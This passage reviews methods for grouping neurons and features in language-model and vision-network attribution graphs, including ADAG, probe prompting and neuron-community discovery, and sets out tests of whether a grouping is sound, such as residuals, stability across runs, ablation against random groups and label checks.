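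In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" and the next word was "Fork". The graph contained several groups for rivers, although the prompt does not mention water. Gemma continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the river groups reflect planning. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so river features help to predict "Fork" whether or not the model has planned the rest. Suppressing the river groups would show how much "Fork" and the later mention of a river depend on them, but it would not by itself distinguish between the two explanations.

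The other prompt ended with "won the Academy Award for Best", and the next word was "Animated". The graph had separate groups for several award categories, including documentaries, which suggests the model was promoting several possible answers at once.

Reducing 1,000 graphs to ten saves a lot of reading, and two useful finds is a reasonable result for a first attempt. The number of interesting graphs among the 990 the filter rejected is unknown, but a researcher could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of them.

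### What the descriptions leave out

The pipeline did much worse at explaining arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Earlier work on Claude had found that one set of features computes the last digit of a sum while another estimates its size. A useful grouping would separate these two processes if Gemma uses them too. Instead, the pipeline produced labels such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits".

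A language model sorted the 1,885 group names by type. It classed 65% as naming something visible in the prompt, such as a digit, and 29% as promoting a number. Only 12 names, or 0.6%, described a step in the arithmetic. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. A group called "digit tokens" is easy to recognise but does not explain how the model adds. High scores therefore show that a group is coherent, but not that it is informative.

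The problem probably begins with the descriptions. When Ameisen and colleagues studied the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that some features were active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Five passages of ordinary text are unlikely to reveal such a pattern, and the sorting steps cannot recover what the descriptions omit. For arithmetic, a better first step would be to describe each feature from its responses to many sums.

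The researchers could also test the groups they formed from these plots. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the tens digit stayed the same, as they would expect if separate features handle the two. They warn against reading too much into the exact number, because suppressing the final 9 in 59 gave 91, which has no equally neat explanation.

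Even accurate descriptions leave out each feature's place in the graph. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline ignores the layer and token where a feature is active, as well as the edges between features. Ignoring the token may often do little harm, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature active at several nearby tokens usually has similar edges at each one. Ignoring the edges is riskier, because two features with the same description may receive input from different parts of the prompt or push the answer in opposite directions.

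A researcher can use these edges, which are already in the graph, to check an automatically generated group before relying on it. If some members of the "say Austin" group raise the score of "Austin" and others lower it, the researcher should split the group before any steering experiment. Otherwise, amplifying the whole group could produce almost no change even though each part has a large effect.

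## Grouping by measured behaviour

A grouping method can include this check from the start by comparing what the units do instead of how a language model describes them. *ADAG*, which Arora's team published in April 2026, does this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It tends to group neurons that are activated by the same input tokens and raise or lower the same outputs. A language model writes the labels only after the groups are formed.

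### Attribution profiles

ADAG uses RelP to trace backwards from the model's five highest output scores, and keeps each neuron whose attribution is more than 0.5% of their sum. For every neuron it keeps, it calculates two lists of numbers, which together make up the neuron's attribution profile:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for token i as it enters the model, and yⱼ is the score of candidate output j. The first list shows how much of the activation came from each token, and the second shows how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each of the five candidates. On the Dallas prompt, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas", raise the score of "Austin" and slightly lower that of "Oklahoma".

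The researchers checked how much people miss by reading only the words around a unit's strongest activations and the tokens it promotes directly. They traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later tokens. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active at an earlier token than the one where the model made it.

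### Combining the two similarities

ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine of their input lists, a, and the cosine of their output lists, b, so overall strength does not matter. The method sets negative cosines to zero and then takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If both cosines are zero, the similarity is zero. This table compares the harmonic rule with a plain average of the original cosines.

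| Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain average | Harmonic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row might describe two neurons that both respond to "Dallas", but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it. The plain average still gives them a small similarity, while the harmonic rule gives them none. Under the harmonic rule, they can end up in the same cluster only if both resemble the same other neurons.

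With several prompts, ADAG averages the similarity of two neurons over the prompts where it kept both. If it kept both on only one of fifty prompts, their similarity comes from that prompt alone.

With a single prompt, the similarity is the harmonic mean for that prompt, with no averaging, and the rest of the method stays the same. But the comparison then uses only five output scores and a few tokens. A neuron for Texas law and one for Texas cities might both respond to "Dallas" and raise "Austin", and only other prompts would distinguish them. Grouping them together may be acceptable for explaining this one answer, since people also put the law feature in the Texas group. All of ADAG's published groupings pool many prompts, so they do not show how well the single-prompt version works.

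### Spectral clustering

The similarities form a network in which each neuron is a node and each pair has a link as strong as its similarity. Spectral clustering divides the network where the links are weak. Let A be the table of similarities, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each neuron's row total from A. The method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers. Every neuron therefore has k coordinates, and k-means sorts the neurons by these coordinates into k groups.

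For example, four neurons might form two pairs. The similarity is 0.8 within a pair, 0.1 between neurons from different pairs, and 1 between a neuron and itself, so every row of A adds up to 2. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The eigenvectors for the first two are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The neurons in the first pair therefore have the coordinates (1, 1), those in the second have (1, −1), and k-means separates them easily. The jump from 0.2 to 0.9 suggests that two groups are enough. ADAG chose k by hand.

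Spectral clustering of neurons is older than attribution graphs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used it to group the neurons in a range of networks and found evidence that the groups captured some specialisation. ADAG applies it only to the neurons that mattered on the chosen prompts.

### How well the groups hold together

The researchers compared nine clustering methods on a set of questions about US state capitals, using three measures:

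- **Balance** is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. A high value usually means that one huge group has absorbed most of the neurons.
- **Silhouette** compares a neuron's average distance from its own group, d₁, with its average distance from the nearest other group, d₂. It equals (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂), so it is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for a neuron that is closer to another group.
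- **Opposing pairs** is the share of pairs within groups whose effects have opposite signs on every candidate output.

These are the results for five of the methods with 64 groups.

| Method | Balance (lower is better) | Silhouette (higher is better) | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG's harmonic rule | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain average, negative values set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
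| The same average, without dividing by D | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| Harmonic rule, without dividing by D | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the two lists joined together | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

ADAG's version gives the best combination of even sizes and consistent effects, but its silhouette score of 0.19 is low. A neuron with that score is only about a fifth closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. With 16 groups, the average score was 0.07. Many neurons would fit almost as well in another group, so a group's exact membership means little.

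The zero for opposing pairs partly results from the method, because the harmonic rule gives such pairs no similarity. The measure is also lenient, since it does not count two neurons as opposing if they agree on four minor candidates but have opposite effects on "Austin".

To label a group, ADAG averages its members' profiles. One language model describes the average profile, and another tries to predict the profile from the description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual profile. On eight handmade groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.774, against 0.779 for an expert's. For outputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.812 and the expert's averaged 0.648. The comparison gives the automatic descriptions an advantage, because the researchers kept the best-scoring of 20 attempts.

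### Removing groups from the state-capitals circuit

The researchers sorted the neurons from all the state-capitals prompts into 64 groups and removed one group at a time by setting its neurons to zero. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing the group "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. All three effects fit the labels. Of the 25 groups they tested on this prompt, 22 left "Austin" above 94%.

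The groups can also explain a mistake. On a prompt whose correct answer was "Atlanta", the model ranked "Georgia" higher. Removing the group "state name bias" put "Atlanta" first, with 43.6% to 34.0% for "Georgia". Removing any of the other groups tested left "Georgia" ahead.

However, ADAG does not clearly separate the two steps of the Dallas circuit. People put the Dallas and Texas features in different groups because they want to see the step from the city to the state. Only one of ADAG's 64 labels mentions Dallas or Texas, and it mentions both. This is probably because a neuron that detects Dallas and a neuron that represents Texas have similar profiles, even if one activates the other. Both are active because of the token "Dallas", and both favour Texan answers. A profile covers only a neuron's relation to the input and the output, so a researcher would have to use the edges between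 neurons to recover the order of the steps.

A label can also be too narrow. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas prompt from nearly 100% to 1%. They describe it as a broad capitals group, which fits this effect much better than the label does.

### Addition

The results for arithmetic were more mixed. The researchers traced 10,000 additions and formed 256 groups. One group was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when the sum was even. These descriptions are more informative than the labels Patel and colleagues got for arithmetic, such as "digit tokens", although ADAG used 10,000 sums.

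For 18 + 24, the top answer stayed 42 when the researchers set any single group to zero or doubled it. Removing a group for even sums raised the combined probability of the wrong answers 41 and 43 from almost zero to 4.3%, a small effect but an expected one, since both numbers are odd. Removing the group "sums near 42" left 42 with a probability of 93.8%. The model seems to have several overlapping ways of reaching the answer, so a group can describe a real part of the computation without being necessary.

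### Steering harmful medical advice

*ADAG* also examines a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. The study that discovered the prompt reported harmful answers 5.5% of the time. *ADAG* reports 28%, but it used a different judge, so its rates can be compared only with each other.

They traced about 150 reworded versions of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, and collected 50 answers for each setting. These five groups had the strongest effects on the share of harmful answers.

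| Label | Neurons | Group set to zero | Group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Changing as few as 13 neurons therefore had a very large effect, which damage to the model's language does not explain. With the first group set to zero, 21% of the answers were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. Even if all the incoherent answers were counted as harmful, at least 67% of all answers were both coherent and harmful.

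The unsteered rate of 28% may be too low a baseline, though. Across the other 15 groups, the two settings gave rates between 18% and 66%, averaging 39%. Disturbing the model at all seems to make harmful answers somewhat more common, so about 40% is a safer baseline for the 88% and 90%, which are still much higher. Smaller differences mean little, because the standard error with 50 answers is about 6 percentage points.

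Some labels are misleading about what happens when a group is removed. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, although its name implies that the model would become less safe. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The model also stopped giving the advice when "urgent medication reminders" was removed, and the researchers suspect this is because the group supports following instructions in general. Someone who used these labels to decide which groups to suppress could easily make the model more dangerous.

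### Probe prompting

Another way to measure behaviour is to run a few related prompts and see where each unit responds. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) does this for transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. It is the June 2026 version of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, mentioned in the previous section.

A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes in a similar style. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "A state in the United States is Texas". The method records where in each probe a feature is most active and distinguishes content words from 87 function words, such as "is" and "the".

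One feature shows why a single prompt is not enough to name a feature. On the original prompt it peaked on "is", so it could have been a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it peaked on several function words, most strongly on "the" just before "capital city", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. The method tries them in the order of this table, and the first match wins.

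| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one content word, in at least 80% of the probes | Texas |
| Say X | Peaks on function words near a content word, in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across much of each probe, with no sharp peak | (capital) related |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper, for a feature that also responds to the painting *Nighthawks* |

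The test for a relationship is whether (peak − average) / peak is below 0.45. A feature with a peak of 10 and an average of 6 scores 0.4 and passes, while one with the same peak and an average of 1 scores 0.9 and fails.

The method merges features with the same role and name into a group, and leaves out features whose role or name is too inconsistent between probes. A researcher can always see and change the rule that placed a feature in a group. Shifting each of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The number of roles is more arbitrary, because three clustering methods found between 8 and 13 natural types of feature.

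The method depends on its list of English function words. On a French prompt, it produced incoherent results until the researchers added French words to the list.

### The swap tests

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing one state's groups and amplifying another's, as in the earlier swap from Texas to California. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the next few words. With 50 states, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps.

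Each swap could use the groups for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination of them, for a total of seven variants. The headline success rate of 72.8% counts a swap as successful if any variant worked. If none did, the researchers searched for a better amplification strength. Without that search, the rate is 69.8%. The best single variant, state and capital together, succeeded in 43.6% of swaps when applied to every pair, and all three groups together succeeded in about 31%. A researcher who had to choose the combination in advance should therefore expect a success rate closer to 43.6%.

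The first control used random features from outside the relevant groups, with as many in each layer as the groups had. It took the best of three random sets for each pair, also searching over strengths, and succeeded in 0.7% of swaps. The second control used the features with the most influence in the attribution graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the groups. It succeeded in 4.2% of swaps.

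The researchers repeated the tests on three other kinds of question.

| Question | Pairs | Best variant for each pair | Best fixed variant | Random sets | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

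The groups did better than both controls in every row, but the result for painters is weak. The influence control covered only 56 of the painter pairs, where the groups' lead of 16.1% to 7.1% could easily be chance. Birardi and Paulo point out that a first name such as "Claude" has many uses unrelated to painting, and that error nodes make up 17% of these graphs.

The paper also reports that single random sets succeeded in 4.6% of the state swaps at the default strength. This conflicts with the 0.7% figure for the best of three sets, which cannot be lower than the average for one set under the same scoring. The conclusion holds whichever figure is correct, because three attempts at 4.6% could succeed on at most 13.8% of pairs before any search for strength.

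A more serious problem is that the researchers could not choose among the seven variants for either control. In an earlier version of one experiment, Texas was always the target of the swap. Swaps using the 200 most influential features succeeded for 82% of the other states when the researchers sorted the features by the groups' labels and tried every variant, but for only 2% when they used the same features as one unsorted set. Much of the groups' advantage therefore comes from sorting the features by meaning, which lets a researcher leave some of them out.

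Extra attempts alone do not produce this gain. When the researchers shuffled the labels of a small set of hand-grouped features and still tried all seven variants, no swap worked.

Leaving out some groups of features helps because they interfere with the swap. For books, amplifying the features for the new book and author succeeded in 66.7% of swaps, but adding those for the character named in the prompt cut this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the interfering features represent what the model reads, while the others represent what it should produce.

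The swaps also show that removing the original answer is weak evidence for a grouping. In the state test, random sets removed it 83.4% of the time, almost as often as the labelled groups did, and in the other three tests they removed it more often than the labelled groups.

### Automatic groups against human ones

The Dallas prompt was the only one in these tests with a public human grouping, so the researchers made Texas the target and used the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. A difference of two states is too small to favour either method. The automatic method supplied the features to suppress in both cases, so only the amplified features differed.

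The automatic grouping keeps 458 features in eight groups, and the human grouping keeps 21 in five. An average swap amplified about 96 features from the automatic groups but only 4 from the human ones. The much smaller human set works about as well. The automatic labels are quick to read, but they are slow to verify because each covers an average of about 57 features.

The automatic grouping has better graph scores, with a completeness of 0.83 against 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.53 against 0.30. These scores treat every ungrouped feature as an error, so keeping more features is bound to raise them. The automatic method's main advantage is speed. It takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, including building the graph, while a person may need two hours.

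Birardi and Paulo did not test ADAG or any other automatic grouping on the same swaps. The swap test requires only a set of labelled groups, so it could be used to compare these groupings.

### Neurons that act together across millions of prompts

ADAG and probe prompting both start from hand-picked prompts. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that recur across ten million varied prompts. For each prompt, they estimated how much every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affected the next token, and recorded the top five in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance.

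The correction for chance matters because some neurons are important on many prompts. If two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together on about 1,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 would be more than 9 standard deviations above that, enough to pass the researchers' threshold of 8. A standard network algorithm, Leiden, then divided the linked neurons into groups at six levels of detail.

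One group has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. Removing all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six and four others changed the probability by only 0.08. Those four others rank among the most important neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts.

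The six neurons can largely substitute for one another. Removing any one of them, even the one with the largest individual effect, made almost no difference. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron disrupted the prediction.

Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on another ten million prompts. On 10.3% of these, they found a group of at most 128 neurons that was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer. With shuffled groups, the figure was about 3%. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses neurons that act earlier in the text. For most prompts, a researcher will find no ready-made group and will have to group the active neurons from scratch.

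## Checking that a grouping is sound

Every method described so far returns groups whether or not the activations have a natural division. NMF with six groups always produces six heatmaps, and a language model asked to name supernodes will name some. A researcher therefore needs tests that a bad grouping would fail. The residual is a sensible first check because it takes only a few lines of code, followed by stability, ablation and labels, which take more work.

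### What the groups leave out

Two measures of the residual R = A − SC are its share of the squared activation, ‖R‖² / ‖A‖², and its attribution, Σ R × G, where G holds the gradients. A residual can be tiny by the first measure and large by the second, because squared error doesn't depend on the gradients.

A grouping can leave a very small residual and still rank two classes in the wrong order. Suppose a layer feeds directly into the class scores, with no constant term, and its squared activations add up to 10,000. The groups reproduce everything except one neuron with an activation of 3, so the squared residual is 3² = 9, or 0.09% of the total. If raising this neuron by 1 lowers the Labrador retriever's lead over the tiger cat by 4, the neuron contributes 3 × (−4) = −12 to that lead. If the groups contribute +10, the full lead is −2, so the network scores "tiger cat" higher, although the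 groups alone would put "Labrador retriever" ahead.

A residual attribution near zero is not conclusive either, because missed contributions of +12 and −12 would cancel. A more direct test is to replace the layer's activations with SC, run the rest of the network and see whether the answer changes. *FACE* reports this test for ResNet-34, using only images the network had classified correctly. With groups from CRAFT, accuracy on images of trains fell from 100% to 40%.

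The same paper compared the size of the residual with the change in the network's predictions. It measured that change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. ICE is an earlier method from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). These are the results on ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | Error in activations | Change in predictions |
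|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| *FACE* | 0.497 | 0.220 |

ICE had the smallest error but changed the predictions most. *FACE* includes the predictions in what it minimises, so it is unsurprising that it changed them little, but ICE and CRAFT both use ordinary NMF, which does not include them. All three methods used the same groups for many images of a class. Groups made for one image should leave a smaller error, but a small error can still come with a large change in the predictions.

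In an attribution graph, the replacement score serves a similar purpose. By this score, about 70% of the influence on the answer started outside the groups in the human grouping of the Dallas prompt. That grouping still worked well in steering experiments, so a large residual means the groups are only part of the explanation, not that they are wrong. The check fails if the answer changes when the network runs on the groups alone, or if the residual's attribution is larger than that of a group the explanation relies on.

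### Whether the same groups come back

Next, the researcher repeats the grouping from several random starts, which scikit-learn users have to request explicitly. To compare two runs, the researcher pairs their groups one to one to maximize the total similarity of the recipes, then looks at each pair. The check fails if a group that matters to the explanation has no close partner in most other runs.

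The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, and a common rule counts two directions as a match if their cosine is above 0.7. This rule is unsafe for NMF because its recipes contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated recipes can pass. If every weight in two unrelated recipes is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average product of two weights is 1/4 and their average square is 1/3, so with hundreds of channels the cosine is about 0.75. Real recipes are usually sparser, which lowers this figure. Shuffling the channels of one run's recipes and matching them again gives a suitable baseline.

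Shared starting points can also create false agreement between runs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between runs. It reported much greater stability for a new version that builds its features from averages of real activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all runs of the new version began with identical features. When they gave each run its own random start in a small language model, the new version's runs ended farther apart than the ordinary one's, with a distance of about 0.35 against 0.17.

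Fel and colleagues measured the stability of NMF and K-means on ten image categories. They repeated each method on different sets of 1,000 images, using the last hidden layer of three classifiers, and compared the matched directions. Lower scores mean closer agreement.

| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
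| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

NMF was less stable than K-means but much more stable than PCA, which is encouraging for groups shared within a category. Groups from a single photograph are probably less stable, because one photograph provides only 196 rows at mixed4d.

### Changing the number of groups or the input

Stability also depends on the number of groups. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) applied NMF to two halves of a set of face photographs and found that the components gradually stopped matching as their number rose to 72. Learned features also match less often when there are more of them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with only 15 features five times. On average, 93.3% of the features matched between two runs, though one pair of runs matched only 80%, or 12 of the 15.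 In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched when there were 512, but only 54.5% matched when there were 32,768.

These results favour small numbers of groups but do not identify the right number. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) suggests running NMF from many random starts for each number of groups and looking for numbers at which the errors hardly vary between runs. It also reports that runs with similar total error can have very different errors at particular entries of the matrix. Two runs with the same total error may therefore produce different groups.

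Adding one group should normally split an existing group or pick up something from the residual. If going from six groups to seven rearranges all of them, the original six were probably not a natural division.

A researcher can also test a grouping by making small changes to the input. GoogLeNet's mixed4d has 14 positions across an image 224 pixels wide, so they are 16 pixels apart. If the researcher shifts the photograph by 16 pixels, the heatmaps should move by one position and the recipes should hardly change, except near the edges. For a prompt, the researcher can reword the same question. A Texas group from "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should reappear for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". If it does not, the group may depend on the wording more than on the fact.

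### Similar groups with different effects

Two groups with similar recipes may still affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a vision model, each from a different random start. Li matched the features between runs, removed a feature and its match separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

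In DINOv2's sixth layer, 12% of pairs passed, and 41% passed in the eleventh layer of another vision model, SigLIP. In DINOv2's eleventh layer, reducing the number of features from 6,144 to 3,072 raised the share that passed from 41% to 70%. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so even 12% is well above chance. But a close match in direction did not guarantee a pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar directions in DINOv2's sixth layer failed.

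Later layers can also enlarge a difference. For one pair, the squared difference between the two features' contributions was 18% of the first contribution at the layer where Li removed them, but the difference between their effects was 45% at the output. A researcher with two groupings of one photograph should therefore remove each group and its match in turn and compare how the class scores change.

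A group that doesn't reappear when the method is rerun may still reflect real structure in the activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, while about 10% of features reappeared in almost none. Together, these unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, but each run divided it into different features.

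If two groups exchange channels from run to run but their combined contribution stays the same, the researcher can merge them and report the result. In the earlier example where the dog and the cat overlapped everywhere, one run might return a recipe for each animal and another might return two recipes that each mix the animals. The two recipes would add up to the same total in both runs, so only the division between them would be unreliable.

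Stable groups can also be wrong. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a layer of 28 edge detectors that varied in three known ways: the angle of the edge, the spacing of the stripes and the order of light and dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary independently, recovered all three properties, while PCA recovered two and NMF none. This shows that NMF can completely miss the structure of a layer. It may still work for ears and whiskers, because it is better suited to parts that are either present or absent than to properties that vary smoothly.

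### Removing a group and comparing it with random groups

If a group matters to the answer, removing it should change the answer more than removing a random group would. The random group should have as many neurons in each layer as the real one, as in Birardi and Paulo's swap tests, and should be drawn only from neurons active on this input. Otherwise, if 95% of a layer's neurons are inactive, a random group of 20 from that layer will contain about one active neuron, and removing almost any real group will have a larger effect.

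Gerasimov and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared stable and unstable features. The unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the model's predictions far more.

The check needs many random groups, because a group with no special importance has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect when compared with 19 of them, and a 1 in 100 chance when compared with 99. The group fails the check if its effect lies within the range of the random groups' effects. It also fails if its effect is large but in the wrong direction, such as when removing a "floppy ear" group raises the score for Labrador.

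Removing a weighted group should subtract only the group's share of each activation. If the puppy and the kitten share a fur channel, setting the whole channel to zero to remove the puppy would also remove part of the kitten.

### When later layers make up for the loss

A small effect from removing a group does not prove that the group is unimportant, because other parts of the network may perform the same function. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons for words after "an". Removing any one of them hardly mattered, but removing all six did.

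The CoinRun network is a partial example of this. Removing the buzzsaw group's effect caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible.

Neither experiment shows whether the backup was already contributing or became more active after the removal. To find out, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the suspected backup units at their original activations. Suppose removing a group lowers a score from 10 to 9, but lowers it to 6 when these later units are held fixed. The group contributed 4 points, and the later units made up for 3 of them after the removal. If holding the later units fixed makes no difference, they did not respond to the removal, but they may have been doing the same work all along. Removing them together with the group would test this.

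### When removal damages the network

Setting a group to zero can also exaggerate its importance. Zero is an ordinary value for a single neuron after a rectifier, but setting many neurons to zero together can produce a combination of activations that never occurs on real inputs. Some neurons are never near zero. If a neuron outputs between 8 and 10 on every image, the next layer may use it as a constant. Setting it to zero changes it by at least 8, although it normally varies by no more than 2. The resulting errors are weak evidence of what the neuron detects.

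In the *ADAG* experiment on medical advice, setting one small group of neurons to zero made about a fifth of the answers incoherent. A researcher who counted only how often the answer changed would have wrongly attributed some of this damage to the group's meaning.

Instead of zeroing the group's activations, it is safer to replace them with their average over other inputs, or with their values on a similar input that lacks the relevant detail. If zeroing has a large effect and replacement has a small one, the group's usual level matters more than anything particular to this input. Averages can also form unusual combinations of activations, so using them isn't completely safe either.

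Researchers can also measure how unusual the altered activations are. Fel and colleagues did this for activations rebuilt from groups, using the distance to the nearest real activation. On EfficientNetV2, the average score was 1.76 for K-means, 1.98 for NMF and 2.44 for PCA. The three methods' scores were much closer to each other on the other two networks. The same measure would work after an ablation. If the altered activations are much farther from real ones than real ones are from each other, the network's response is weak evidence about the grouping.

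### Testing the label on new examples

A label is a prediction about which inputs will activate the group. To test it, the researcher sets aside some images or passages before writing the label. Another person or a language model then uses the label to pick out the ones that activate the group. The label fails the test if it works on the examples used to write it but does little better than guessing on those set aside.

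The wrong options have to be hard to rule out. Almost any label about dogs would distinguish a "floppy ear" group's images from photographs of bridges, so the test should include dogs with upright ears and brown cushions with a fur-like texture. For a "Texas" group, it should include passages about Oklahoma. The label should also let a researcher predict the effect of removing the group. In the *ADAG* experiment, "medication safety deflection" would have failed this test, because removing the group eliminated the harmful answers.

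### Whether people recognise combinations more easily than neurons

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (first titled *Local vs distributed representations*), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested how well people recognise what a unit responds to. They recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 completed the study successfully.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images shared the pattern of the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For some participants the units were single neurons, and for others they were combinations of neurons found by NMF.

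| Network | Contrasting images | Single neurons | NMF combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers added the second experiment after noticing that participants could sometimes answer by category alone. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, the new image without a monkey was probably the right choice. When the contrasting images came from similar categories, the advantage of combinations on ResNet-50 grew from about 5 percentage points to 9. The researchers consider this control only partly successful.

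People recognised NMF combinations more easily than single neurons, although they also recognised single neurons fairly well. The combinations affected the class scores at least as much as the neurons did, and people recognised the combinations more easily in later layers.

However, the study tested shared directions, not groups made for one input. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and fitted ten combinations to them. They kept the combination that was strongest on the largest number of them, which may have favoured combinations with a clear theme. A group made for one photograph isn't based on such a set of images, so it may be harder to recognise in other images. The same task would work for such a group if the researcher ranked new images by how strongly they activate its recipe.

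### Readable features in untrained networks

People may easily recognise a pattern that the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models with random weights, which cannot produce sensible text.

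A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the difference was clearer in small models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, which removed any connection between a token and its activations. The scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect meaningless features, but it often failed to distinguish learned features from unlearned ones.

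A network with random weights still preserves some of the structure of its input text. If the word "capital" always enters the network as the same vector, it will leave a recognisable trace in later layers. An autoencoder can find that trace, and "the word capital" is an accurate and readable label for it, even though the network has learned nothing about capitals.

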